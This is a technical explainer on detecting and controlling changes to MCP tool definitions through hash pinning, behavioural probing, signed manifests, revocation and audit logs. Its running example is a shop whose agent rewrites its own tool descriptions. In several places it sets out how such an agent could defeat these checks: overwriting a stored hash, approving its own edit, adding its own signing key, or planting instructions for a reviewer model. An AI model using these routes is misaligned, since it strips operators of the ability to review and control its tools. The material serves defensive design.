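A client or catalogue can detect a rewritten tool description only if it kept a record of the approved version. Pinning means recording that version, usually as a hash, and then blocking or flagging anything that differs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP has no built-in check of this kind. According to *ETDI* (2025), clients typically do not recheck a tool's full definition after the user approves the tool.

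### The procedure

Let d be a tool's definition, c(d) its canonical form (one fixed way of writing the same content), and H a hash function. Pinning then takes six steps:

1. Collect every field that the model or client uses: the name, the description, both schemas, the annotations, and any general instructions that the server sends.
2. Put these fields into canonical form, with the keys in a fixed order and the same treatment of spaces every time.
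3. Compute H1 = H(c(d)) for the version that a person approves.
4. Store H1 and the approved text where the agent cannot write.
5. Whenever the client fetches the tool list, compute H2 = H(c(d′)) from the definition d′ that it receives.
6. If H2 = H1, pass the definition to the model. If not, block the tool or ask a person.

A hash mismatch shows that something changed but not what, so step 4 stores the text as well as the hash. A separate hash for each tool lets the client tell which tool changed. The client also needs a list of approved tool names, because a new tool has no stored hash to compare against.

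If the agent can write to the store that holds the pinned hash, H1, it can replace H1 with the hash of its own edited definition, and the check will pass. A signature is also needed to prove who approved the text, because a matching hash does not show this.

### Why the canonical form matters

Two servers can send the same JSON with the keys in a different order or with extra line breaks. These differences don't change the model's task, but they do change a hash of the raw text. Programs therefore sort the keys before hashing. For instance, ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* documents a hash of each tool's schema that doesn't depend on key order.

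Spaces inside a description are harder to handle because they are part of the text. A program can count them or ignore them, as long as it applies the same rule when it stores a hash and when it checks it. In Bharti's study, the scanner stripped whitespace from each registry blurb before hashing it, but a later check mistakenly hashed the raw text. The check flagged 781 of 18,543 stored verdicts as out of date, and 34 of those flags were false.

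These were hashes of registry descriptions, but a client that pins tool definitions could make the same mistake. A reviewer who opened one of the 34 cases would have found two texts that looked identical. Bharti advises anyone who recomputes a stored hash to follow the original program's steps exactly or, better, to run its code.

A canonical form can also remove too much. If it dropped punctuation, "No receipt needed" and "No, receipt needed" would have the same hash. Whether to ignore the order of the tools is less clear. Ignoring it prevents false alarms when a server lists the same tools in a new order, but a model may be more likely to choose the first tool listed, so a server could reorder its tools to influence that choice without changing the hash.

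### Trust on first use

The client has no earlier version to compare the first one with. Under trust on first use, it accepts whatever definition it receives at the first connection and checks later versions against that one. If an agent wrote the kettle rule into `orders_lookup` before the shop's client first connected, the client would pin the definition with the rule in it and raise an alarm when somebody removed the rule.

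A person can reduce this weakness by reading the first version before the model does, but they must read the text the server currently sends, not an older copy. After removing the false alarms, Bharti found 747 verdicts that applied to text no longer in the registry. In 379 of them, the text had already been replaced when the scanner checked it, because the scanner was reading an outdated copy. A client avoids this problem if it fetches a definition once, shows that copy to the reviewer and hashes the same copy.

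### Three edits to one manifest

Suppose the shop's server offers three tools, and an agent edits all of them overnight. It rewrites the description of `orders_lookup`, renames `returns_start` to `returns_create`, and adds an optional parameter to `refunds_issue`. Each tool has its own approved hash H1 and its own new hash H2:

| Tool | Approved | Current | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders_lookup` | H1 | H2 | Changed |
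| `refunds_issue` | H1 | H2 | Changed |
| `returns_start` | H1 | None | Missing |
| `returns_create` | None | H2 | New |

The stored text makes a line-by-line comparison possible. A minus marks a line from the approved version and a plus marks a line from the new one (the example shortens the schemas):

```
  orders_lookup
-   description: Look up one order by its number.
+   description: Look up one order by its number. Use this
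+     first for any problem with an order.
    order_id: string, required

  refunds_issue
    description: Refund an order. Call returns_start first.
    amount: number, required
+   confirmation_email: string, optional
    order_id: string, required

- returns_start
-   description: Start a return for a delivered order.
-   order_id: string, required

+ returns_create
+   description: Start a return for a delivered order.
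+   order_id: string, required
```

The agent made three edits, but the comparison lists four tools because one edit was a rename, which appears as a deletion and an addition. This happens because an MCP tool has no permanent identifier apart from its name, and the program pairs old and new tools by name. The program could also hash each definition without the name and suggest a probable rename when a deleted tool's hash matches an added tool's. This would help the reviewer, but it would not prove that the same function still runs behind the new name.

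The reviewer should ask which requests will lead the assistant to use `orders_lookup` because of the sentence added to its description. "Any problem with an order" includes damaged goods, which customers usually want to return. The new sentence may work well if the assistant looks up the order and then starts the return, but badly if it stops after the lookup. The shop can check which happens by repeating its earlier test on the complete set of tools.

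For the rename, the reviewer should check what still depends on the old name. Permission rules for `returns_start` will not cover `returns_create`. The description of `refunds_issue` also still includes an instruction to call `returns_start` first. That tool no longer exists, so the model may get an error or issue the refund without a return. The comparison does not mark this instruction because its line has not changed, and a reviewer who reads only the marked lines will miss it. The reviewer therefore has to read each description alongside the others.

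The new parameter deserves the most attention, even though existing calls still work without it. The reviewer should ask who supplies the address, what the confirmation contains and whether the server restricts where the confirmation can be sent. If the model copies an address from a customer's message, someone could receive another customer's refund details. The reviewer should also ask what problem the agent was trying to solve, since the approved version apparently worked without this field.

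The hash changes from H1 to H2 whether an edit corrects a spelling mistake or adds a way to send out personal data, so comparing the hashes doesn't show how serious the edit is.

### What existing programs check

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (April 2025) presented one of the early programs for pinning tools. mcp-scan connects to the servers in a user's configuration files, hashes their tools and warns about changed descriptions. According to Invariant Labs' *Scanning with mcp-scan scan*, this scan runs only when somebody starts it. If a server changes a description between scans, the model can read the new text before the user gets a warning.

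mcp-scan also looks for suspicious content. According to Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, it reports a description that mentions a tool from another server as a security threat. That rule would not flag the stale reference in `refunds_issue`, because both tools belong to the shop's server.

The program has since changed owners, and Rubinlake's *Agent Scan* reports that the mcp-scan package now installs Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk. Snyk's project description, in a copy from May 2026, no longer lists tool pinning as a feature, so users of the old program may want to check whether they still have it. To read a local server's definitions, Agent Scan has to run the server's launch command, which could do harm, so it first shows the command and prompts for consent.

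mcp-context-protector, from the security company Trail of Bits, is stricter. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the client and the server and passes messages on. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes how it blocks all of a new server's features until the user has reviewed the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions. If a tool later changes or a new one appears, the proxy withholds that tool from the client. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. Unapproved wording therefore never reaches the model through these fields.

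Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, the project's own guide, adds some details that affect how much protection users get:

- The proxy compares server instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas. Annotations are not on that list, so a server could apparently mark a tool as read-only without breaking the pin.
- It checks when it connects and again when the server announces a change.
- It identifies a server by its launch command or web address, so a changed command requires a new approval. Claude Code, in Belt's test, compared only the server's name.
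- It stores approvals in a file in the user's home directory by default. An agent that can edit the user's files could add its own approval there, unless the operator moves the file or restricts the agent.

Smaller projects differ in when they check definitions and where they keep the approved version. mcpproxy's *MCPX_QUARANTINE_TOOL_CHANGED*, a help page for blocked tools, describes a proxy that hashes definitions again at every reconnection. If a definition has changed, the proxy shows the old and new text side by side and blocks the tool until the user approves it. mcp-warden keeps the approved version in a signed file and fails a project's automatic checks when the server's tools differ from that version. This catches changes before a team merges them, but not changes a remote server makes afterwards.

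mcpseal also writes its hashes to a file, and one command, `mcpseal approve`, accepts a tool's current definition. An agent with a shell could run that command itself. If the file is in the team's repository, the new hash at least appears in the next code review.

Neither Invariant Labs nor Trail of Bits has published a detection rate. A rate for hashing alone would not be very informative, because any edit to a covered field changes the hash. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers reject a harmful edit after the alarm, but nobody seems to have published that.

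### When the definition stays the same and the tool changes

A pin covers a tool's definition, but the code or service behind it can still change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *ProbeID*. They installed 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions, recorded how 59 tools responded to a set of inputs, and resent the same inputs eleven times over eleven weeks.

The answers of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same. Three of these tools report the weather or air quality, so their answers should change. A fourth recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. On a scale from 0 (same answers) to 1 (completely different), the difference between its new and original answers grew from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 by day 55, probably because of the online service it queries.

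The other three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers accept a wide range of versions of a software library they depend on, and the reinstallation evidently brought in one that words error messages differently. None of the seven changes appears malicious. They show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its server's version number stays the same, but 7 of 59 is not a rate of faulty or dangerous tools.

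ProbeID detects such changes by testing the tool itself:

1. When a person approves a tool, the system generates inputs that fit its schema, up to 512 in the main tests, and records the answers.
2. It puts the answers into canonical form by removing known variable fields, such as timestamps, and sorting the keys.
3. Before a later use, it secretly picks m of these inputs (the probes) and sends them to the current tool.
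4. It scores the difference between each new answer and the recorded one from 0 to 1 and takes the average, D.
5. It accepts the tool if D is small enough and otherwise refuses it.

The choice of probes is secret because an altered tool that knew them could give the old answers to those inputs and new answers to everything else. If a tool has changed on a share φ of its inputs, the chance that at least one of m random probes reveals it is

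1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ.

With φ = 0.3 and eight probes, this is about 94%. Chen and colleagues tested the formula on two real programs that write data as JSON with small differences, such as 62.0 instead of 62. When the programs differed on about 30% of inputs, eight probes distinguished them in 95% of trials.

One different answer is not always enough for a refusal, because some tools vary by themselves. Let s be the average difference between two sets of answers from the unchanged tool. The standard rule accepts the current tool if

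D ≤ s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where δ is the permitted probability of error, set at 0.05. The square root is about 0.06 for 512 probes and 0.24 for 32. For a single probe it is 1.36, which is more than the largest possible difference, so the system can never refuse a tool that it has only one probe for.

This explains most of the misses among the 59 real tools. With up to 32 probes per tool and a score of 0 or 1 for each answer, the rule refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had one recorded probe each, and the fourth was too variable. The results of the main tests were:

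| Test | Changes missed | Unchanged tools refused |
|---|---|---|
| Real tools over eleven weeks | 4 of 7 | 1, because of a measurement fault |
| Replaced tools that gave an agent wrong values | 2 of 10 | None in 269 checks |
| Local tools altered on 5% of inputs | 14 of 22 | None with all 512 probes |

In the second test, the researchers replaced four servers with versions that kept the same tool definitions but sometimes returned wrong values, and an agent used them to work on 16 tasks. Without ProbeID, 93 of 1,476 checkable calls returned a wrong value, and 15 of the 16 tasks had at least one such call. With ProbeID, this fell to 20 of 1,159 calls and nine tasks. The benchmark rated every task a success in both cases, so an operator who checked only whether tasks succeeded would not have noticed the wrong values.

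All 20 remaining errors came from two tools whose probes could not trigger the changed behavior. One tool calculates with a stored table of numbers, but the probes referred to tables that did not exist, so the original and the replacement returned the same error. The other had only seven possible probes, and none triggered the altered function. Sending more of the same probes would not reveal the change in either tool.

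The third test used 38 tools, and the researchers fixed its rules before collecting the data. On 14 of the 22 local tools, altering 5% of inputs produced an average difference of at most 0.053, below the 0.06 threshold. A sharper rule, which the researchers added after seeing the results, caught these cases when it used all 512 probes.

The sharper rule also rejected every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers. Even the standard rule rejected five of seven local tools after an update added a field to their answers, and all 16 tools whose error messages had been reworded. ProbeID can't distinguish an improvement from a fault, so each accepted update needs a new set of recorded answers. Recording answers for the 77 tools in the second test took 76,174 calls.

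Routine checks take less work but can still be slow. A check that used every recorded input took 0.66 seconds on a typical local tool (512 probes) and about 4.2 minutes on a weather tool that queries an online service (96 probes). Scoring each answer as either the same or different often needs far fewer probes. With at most 32 probes per check, this method protected the agent about as well as partial scoring with 512, and it made 8,412 probe calls instead of 126,428.

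A language model can also compare the answers. In a test of finding the original tool among eight copies with the same description, ProbeID and a 32-billion-parameter model each picked it about 95% of the time, while a definition hash did no better than chance. The model took 3.4 seconds per decision on a GPU, and ProbeID took 3.5 milliseconds on a CPU core. These times exclude the probe calls that both methods need.

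Probing requires running the tool, which limits where the shop could use it. The shop could test `orders_lookup` with invented orders whose status never changes. Testing `refunds_issue` on the live system would pay out money, so that tool needs a separate test copy. Either tool would still pass if it returned correct answers while secretly sending customer data elsewhere. Like a pin, ProbeID uses the first version as the reference, including any faults the tool already had when the system recorded its answers.

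### When every improvement breaks the pin

Pinning suits tools that rarely change. An agent that improves its tools every night triggers the check every night, because the check flags every edit, good or bad. If the agent revises 12 tools a night and each review takes five minutes, someone spends an hour each morning on approvals. Trail of Bits warns that alert fatigue may lead users to miss signs of malicious behaviour or stop using the controls.

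Automatic approval saves people the work of reviewing changes, but it replaces H1 with H2 whenever they differ, so no edit fails the check. The record of changes still helps people find and undo a bad edit, but it doesn't stop the model from reading that edit first. Permanent exceptions have a similar effect. According to Invariant Labs, mcp-scan shows a whitelisted tool in green even if the program detects a problem.

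If the tools an agent writes or changes last only for the current session, most don't need review. The next session starts again from the approved definitions, as with servers added through Docker's gateway, so a badly worded rule can't mislead later sessions. The rule can still cause lasting damage in its own session, such as a wrongly issued refund, so the agent's permissions matter as much as before. The shop also can't reuse good tools in later sessions unless somebody reviews them.

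Batched review still allows lasting edits, but they take effect more slowly. The agent saves its edits to a draft while other agents keep using the approved manifest, and a reviewer compares the two once a week. If the agent has rewritten one description five times, the reviewer sees a single difference. The reviewer also sees all the tools together and can run one test on the whole set, which would probably have exposed the stale reference in `refunds_issue`.

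Comparing the draft with the last approved version also reveals small edits that add up. An agent might widen a rule from "the recalled kettle" to "recalled products" and then to "faulty products", and each step could look reasonable to someone who sees only the previous one. However, a useful correction may wait for days, and reviewers may skim a long list of changes. For servers that change often, Trail of Bits recommends central review by security engineers, who could review such batches more expertly than individual users.

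A second model can check every edit at once without fatigue. While the user reviews a change, mcp-context-protector can run a guardrail model, which is trained to detect attacks, on the same change, but the user still decides. Leaving the decision to the user is sensible because detectors in earlier experiments often missed harmful text that did not look like a command, and a judge model misjudged some individual edits. A second model may also miss the same things as the first, especially if both are versions of the same model.

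For the shop, the three methods work better together than alone. Experiments can stay within a session, and lasting edits can go into a weekly batch that a second model sorts by apparent risk. A person should still approve new tools, renames, new parameters and any sentence that affects another tool, since an error there can change what agents are able to do. A spelling correction could go through once it passes the whole-set test. If this still leaves too many changes to read carefully, the agent should edit its tools less often.

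## Signing tool definitions, and who should hold the key

A digital signature stops an agent from approving its own edit by replacing the stored hash, as long as the agent cannot use the signing key. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives the public one to everyone who needs to check signatures. With H and c as in the pinning procedure, the signature σ on a definition d is

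σ = Sign(private key, H(c(d))),

and the client accepts it if

Verify(public key, H(c(d)), σ) = true.

Anyone can compute a hash, but only someone with the private key can compute a matching signature. A valid signature therefore shows which key was used to sign this exact text, but not who used it or whether they had read the text.

The client must also know in advance which public keys to trust. *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a format from the open-source project Assay, adds to each definition a block containing the hash, the signing time, a key identifier and the public key. An agent could sign with a new key and put the matching public key in the block, and the signature would verify. The client therefore has to compare that key with a list that the agent cannot edit.

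### How ETDI checks a definition

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which three security researchers proposed in 2025, adds signatures to MCP. *ETDI* describes these steps:

1. The tool's provider creates a key pair and makes the public key available, for example through the client application or a trusted registry.
2. The provider writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs all of it.
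3. The client checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model.
4. The client compares the version and hash with those the user last approved, and asks the user again if they differ.
5. After approval, the client stores the new version, hash and permissions.

The paper's sample code treats the possible cases as follows:

| What the client receives | What the sample code does |
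|---|---|
| A signature that fails the check | Rejects the tool |
| A tool it has never seen | Asks the user |
| The approved version with the approved text | Accepts the tool |
| The approved version number with different text | Logs tampering and asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy |

The sample contains no such policy. After the warning, it records the older version as approved and accepts the tool. Developers who copy the code should change this, because an old signature remains valid. If the shop signed a faulty kettle rule and later corrected it, a server could still send the faulty version with its genuine signature. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds a freshness check that rejects stale manifests.

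ETDI is also inconsistent about which edits need a new version number. One passage requires one for any change to the definition, and another only for changes to permissions or the schema. Under the narrower rule, a provider could add the kettle rule to `orders_lookup` and keep the version number. The sample code would still detect the changed hash, but the broader rule is safer for text that influences a model's behavior.

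A signature, like a pin, does not cover the code behind the tool. In one of ETDI's examples, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents while its name and version stay the same. ETDI lets providers include a hash of the technical contract for the service behind the tool, so that a changed contract requires a new version. But a provider can change what the service does without changing its contract.

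ETDI assumes that the user and the client application are trustworthy. Its developers published demonstration code but no measurements of how many attacks it stops.

### Adding identities and a second model

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a broader system, the Secure Model Context Protocol. Users, agents, servers and tools register in a central registry, which gives each a 32-character identity code and a digital credential. Both sides of a connection check each other's credentials before they exchange anything else. The registry also keeps each tool's version history and verifies the signature on the tool's description.

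A tool keeps its identity code when its operator updates it, so the code identifies the tool rather than a particular wording of its description. SMCP therefore protects better against impostors than against a bad edit by a registered party. Hou and colleagues give worked examples but no tests.

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, did test a combination of defences. The client checks a signature on each definition, a second model reads the description for hidden instructions, and fixed rules block suspicious phrases such as "bypass filter". The researchers used tools they had built themselves, each with a harmless and a malicious description. Against malicious descriptions, they measured how often the system blocked the unsafe call:

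| Defence | Unsafe calls blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 41.2% |
| Signatures only | 47.0% |
| Second model only | 63.6% |
| Combined | 72.2% |

More than a quarter of the unsafe calls still went through with the combined defences. The system also blocked 21.6% of harmless calls and completed 78.4% of tasks.

The small gain from signatures is hard to interpret. A signature check should stop all malicious descriptions that lack a trusted signature and none that have one. The rise from 41.2% to 47.0% may reflect a mix of these cases, or chance. The test also did not cover the attack that signatures address best, in which somebody alters a definition after approval, so it provides little evidence of how well signing works for its main purpose.

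The 41.2% baseline is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports that GPT-4 blocked 60% of calls under the same type of attack. An early version of the paper also gives false-positive rates above 90%, but its formula counts the harmless calls that the models allowed.

### What MCP and Windows require

MCP does not require signed tool definitions. Its index of final and accepted proposals, in a copy from 28 November 2026, contains no title about signing them. The official registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it cannot sign them. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) lists the lack of "capability attestation", a proof that a server is entitled to the abilities it claims, among MCP's basic weaknesses and calls for a revision that makes this proof mandatory.

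*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed tool definitions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit, and not a standard. The draft has five trust levels and requires signed tool definitions only at the top two. It also prescribes one canonical form, because programming languages can write the same value differently. JavaScript turns the number 1.0 into 1, while Python keeps 1.0, so a signature made in one language could fail verification in the other.

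Microsoft has gone furthest towards a working rule. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that servers in the Windows 11 registry would need code signing and that their tool definitions could not change at runtime. According to Microsoft's later documentation, Windows runs servers from its registry in a separate, restricted environment by default. To run there, a server must come in an MSIX package, a Windows installation format, with a fixed `tools/list` response in its manifest. That response must match what the server returns when it runs.

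Windows normally installs an MSIX package only if it has a trusted signature, so the publisher's signature should also cover the tool definitions in the package. An agent that rewrites descriptions every night would need a new package release for each edit.

The rule has gaps. Users can register remote servers by hand, and a signature on a local package cannot stop a remote server from changing what it sends. Servers in the MCPB bundle format cannot yet run in the restricted environment. The Windows registry was available only in preview builds, with an experimental setting turned on, when Origin examined it.

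The proposals are at different stages:

| Proposal | What somebody signs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *ETDI* | Each tool definition | Demonstration code |
| SMCP, by Hou and colleagues | Credentials, tool metadata and log entries | Design, with reference software planned |
| Layered defence by Jamshidi and colleagues | Each tool definition | Laboratory test |
| MCPS, by Sharif | Definitions and messages | Internet-Draft |
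| Assay | Each tool definition | Published format |
| Microsoft's Windows rules | The package that contains the tool list | Documented, seen in preview builds |

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a separate service that scans tool definitions for changes and hidden instructions. The service signs messages with a secret that both sides share. Since either side could have produced the signature, it cannot prove to an outsider who approved a text.

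### When an agent writes the text

Most of these proposals assume that the provider who signs a definition has decided what it should contain. If an agent can use the provider's key, it can sign its own edits. The signature then proves where the text came from, but not that anyone reviewed it. Sharif makes the same distinction for human signers, noting that a malicious operator can validly sign a poisoned definition.

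An agent may be able to use a signing key that nobody meant to give it. Many coding agents run with the user's own file permissions, so they can read a private key in the user's home directory. Jamshidi and colleagues recommend a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key. This prevents an agent from copying the key, but an agent with permission to request signatures can still sign with it.

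The shop could divide the work like this:

1. The agent writes a draft of the whole manifest. It may sign the draft with its own key, which clients do not trust, to record who wrote it.
2. A review service puts the draft into canonical form, compares it with the approved manifest and tests the complete set of tools.
3. A reviewer reads the differences and approves or rejects the draft.
4. If the reviewer approves, the service signs the manifest with the review key. The signed text includes the server's address, a version number and an expiry date.
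5. The server sends the signed manifest, and the client passes its definitions to the model only if every check succeeds.

For a manifest m with signature σ, the client's rule is to load m only if

- Verify(review key, H(c(m)), σ) = true,
- the version of m is at least as high as the last one the client accepted,
- m has not expired, and
- H(c(m)) is not on the list of revoked hashes.

Approval queues such as the one in Hermes Agent already separate writing from approving. A signature lets a client check later whether the file has been edited since it was approved.

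Signing the whole manifest is better than signing each tool separately. In the earlier example, the definition of `refunds_issue` included an instruction to call `returns_start`, which the agent had renamed `returns_create`. If each tool had its own signature, a server could combine the old `refunds_issue` with the new `returns_create`, and both signatures would be valid. The drawback is that correcting a single spelling mistake requires signing the whole manifest again. If callers with different permissions see different tools, the shop also needs a signed manifest for each group.

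| Party | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its drafts | The approved text or the client's trusted keys |
| Reviewer | Which text gets a valid signature | The code behind the tools |
| Server operator | The code, and when to send a new manifest | The approved text, without breaking the signature |
| Client operator | The trusted keys and the loading rules | The text that the review key has signed |

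This division works only if each party has no more access than the table lists for it. An agent that can also edit the client's settings could add its own key to the trusted list.

The reviewer has the most power over the wording, because no one checks what the reviewer signs. For tools that pay out money, the shop could require two people to sign.

Keeping the key from the agent does little if the signing service automatically signs every draft that passes a syntax check, because the agent can still get a signature for almost any text. Having a model review each draft is a stronger check, but the draft could contain instructions aimed at that model.

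### Withdrawing a bad approval

Suppose the reviewer signs version 14 of the manifest on Monday without noticing the kettle rule, and the shop discovers it on Wednesday. The signature remains mathematically valid, so the shop has to tell clients to stop accepting it:

1. The reviewer adds the hash of version 14 to a signed list of revoked manifests.
2. The reviewer signs version 15 with the wording of version 13. Sending version 13 again would not work, because clients refuse older versions.
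3. Clients fetch the list, delete their saved copies of version 14 and end any sessions that loaded it, since the rule is still in those models' context.
4. Staff look for returns that the assistant started under version 14 and correct them.

A client that checks the list every five minutes stops using the bad text within about five minutes. If it loses its connection to the list, it may continue until the signature expires, which could take up to a week with seven-day signatures. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay, but the service must sign unchanged manifests more often, and a service outage could leave the assistant without tools.

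In the version of ETDI that uses OAuth, a common standard for granting access, an identity provider issues a token for each tool version and can revoke it. SMCP can lock or deactivate a registered tool's account. Locking the account makes sense when a credential is stolen, but when the problem is one bad sentence in the tool's definition, it disables a tool that worked well until recently.

A stolen review key requires more work. The thief can sign any text, so clients must stop trusting the key, and the shop must re-sign all its good manifests with a new one. The thief can also backdate a manifest, so the signing time in it does not show whether it was signed before the theft. An independent log that records when each signature arrived would help.

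### False descriptions and tools made during a task

A signed description can be false from the start or become false later. The shop's reviewer might approve the statement that `orders_lookup` returns the expected delivery date. If the delivery company later sends the latest possible date in the same field, the signature stays valid and a pinned hash would still match, but customers get misleading answers.

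The text can also be true but badly worded. In an example from Jamshidi and colleagues, an email tool's description contains the instruction "include relevant user details for context". A reviewer might find this helpful, but it could lead an assistant to send personal information that the recipient does not need.

Signing also takes time, which is a problem for agents such as Alita that build a tool during a task. If the task takes ten minutes and the reviewer reads drafts once a day, the signature comes too late. The shop could treat the new tool like any other session-only edit. The agent would use it unsigned, in a sandbox without access to customer data or payments, and later sessions could use it only after it was signed.

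Alternatively, the shop could sign one general tool that runs code in a sandbox. The agent would pass its new code to that tool as an argument, so every loaded definition would still have a signature. But the reviewer would have approved only the sandbox and its limits, not the code, so safety would depend on how little the sandbox lets the code access.

### Tracing an odd action to its definition

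On Thursday, a customer complains that the assistant started a return when she only wanted a missing screw. To find the cause, the shop needs to know which tool definitions the model had in its context when it started the return.

SMCP's sample log entry would not be enough to find the cause. It includes the user, the agent, the tool's identifier, the policy decision and a summary of the result, but neither the tool's version nor a hash of its definition. The version is in the original request, so an investigator could find it if the shop had also kept the request. But the record covers only the tool that the assistant called, `returns_start`, whose definition has not changed, while the cause is a sentence in the definition of `orders_lookup`.

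The record therefore has to identify every definition that the client loaded. In shortened form, it could be:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T14:05:11Z",
  "trace_id": "7c1e94",
  "agent": "customer-assistant",
  "model": "model-name-and-version",
  "called_tool": "returns_start",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-10482" },
  "manifest_version": 14,
  "manifest_hash": "sha256:8f2c61",
  "loaded_tools": ["orders_lookup", "returns_start", "refunds_issue"],
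  "signing_key": "review-key-3",
  "user_confirmation": false,
  "result": "return started"
}
```

The client should write this record because it supplies the model's input, while the server receives only the calls. The `trace_id` links the client's record to the server's. MCP already has an approved convention for passing such identifiers.

As with pinning, the shop must keep the text of every signed manifest as well as its hash. Each stored copy needs its own record of which agent drafted it and from what material, who approved it, which tests they ran, and when the approval began and ended.

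The time of a call does not reliably show which manifest a client used, because two clients can use different saved copies at the same moment. This is a problem for shorter records, such as the signed records of tool-call decisions in the IETF Internet-Draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026). They contain the tool's name, the decision, a tier and the time, but leave out the request to protect private data. Adding the manifest's hash would link the action to the manifest without exposing the customer's message.

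The records also need protection from the parties they describe. In SMCP's example, the tool service signs its own log entry, so a compromised service could sign a false one. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* instead uses a Merkle log, which combines the hashes of all entries in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing an old entry changes the root. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Someone outside the operator's organization must keep copies of earlier roots, or the operator could rebuild the whole log. Even then, the log won't show calls that were never recorded.

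With these records, the shop can trace the return to version 14, compare that version with version 13 to find the added sentence, and see which agent wrote it and who approved it. The added sentence is a likely cause of the return, but the assistant might have started the return anyway. To check, the shop can run the customer's request many times with each version, on a test copy of the tools, and count how often the assistant starts a return.
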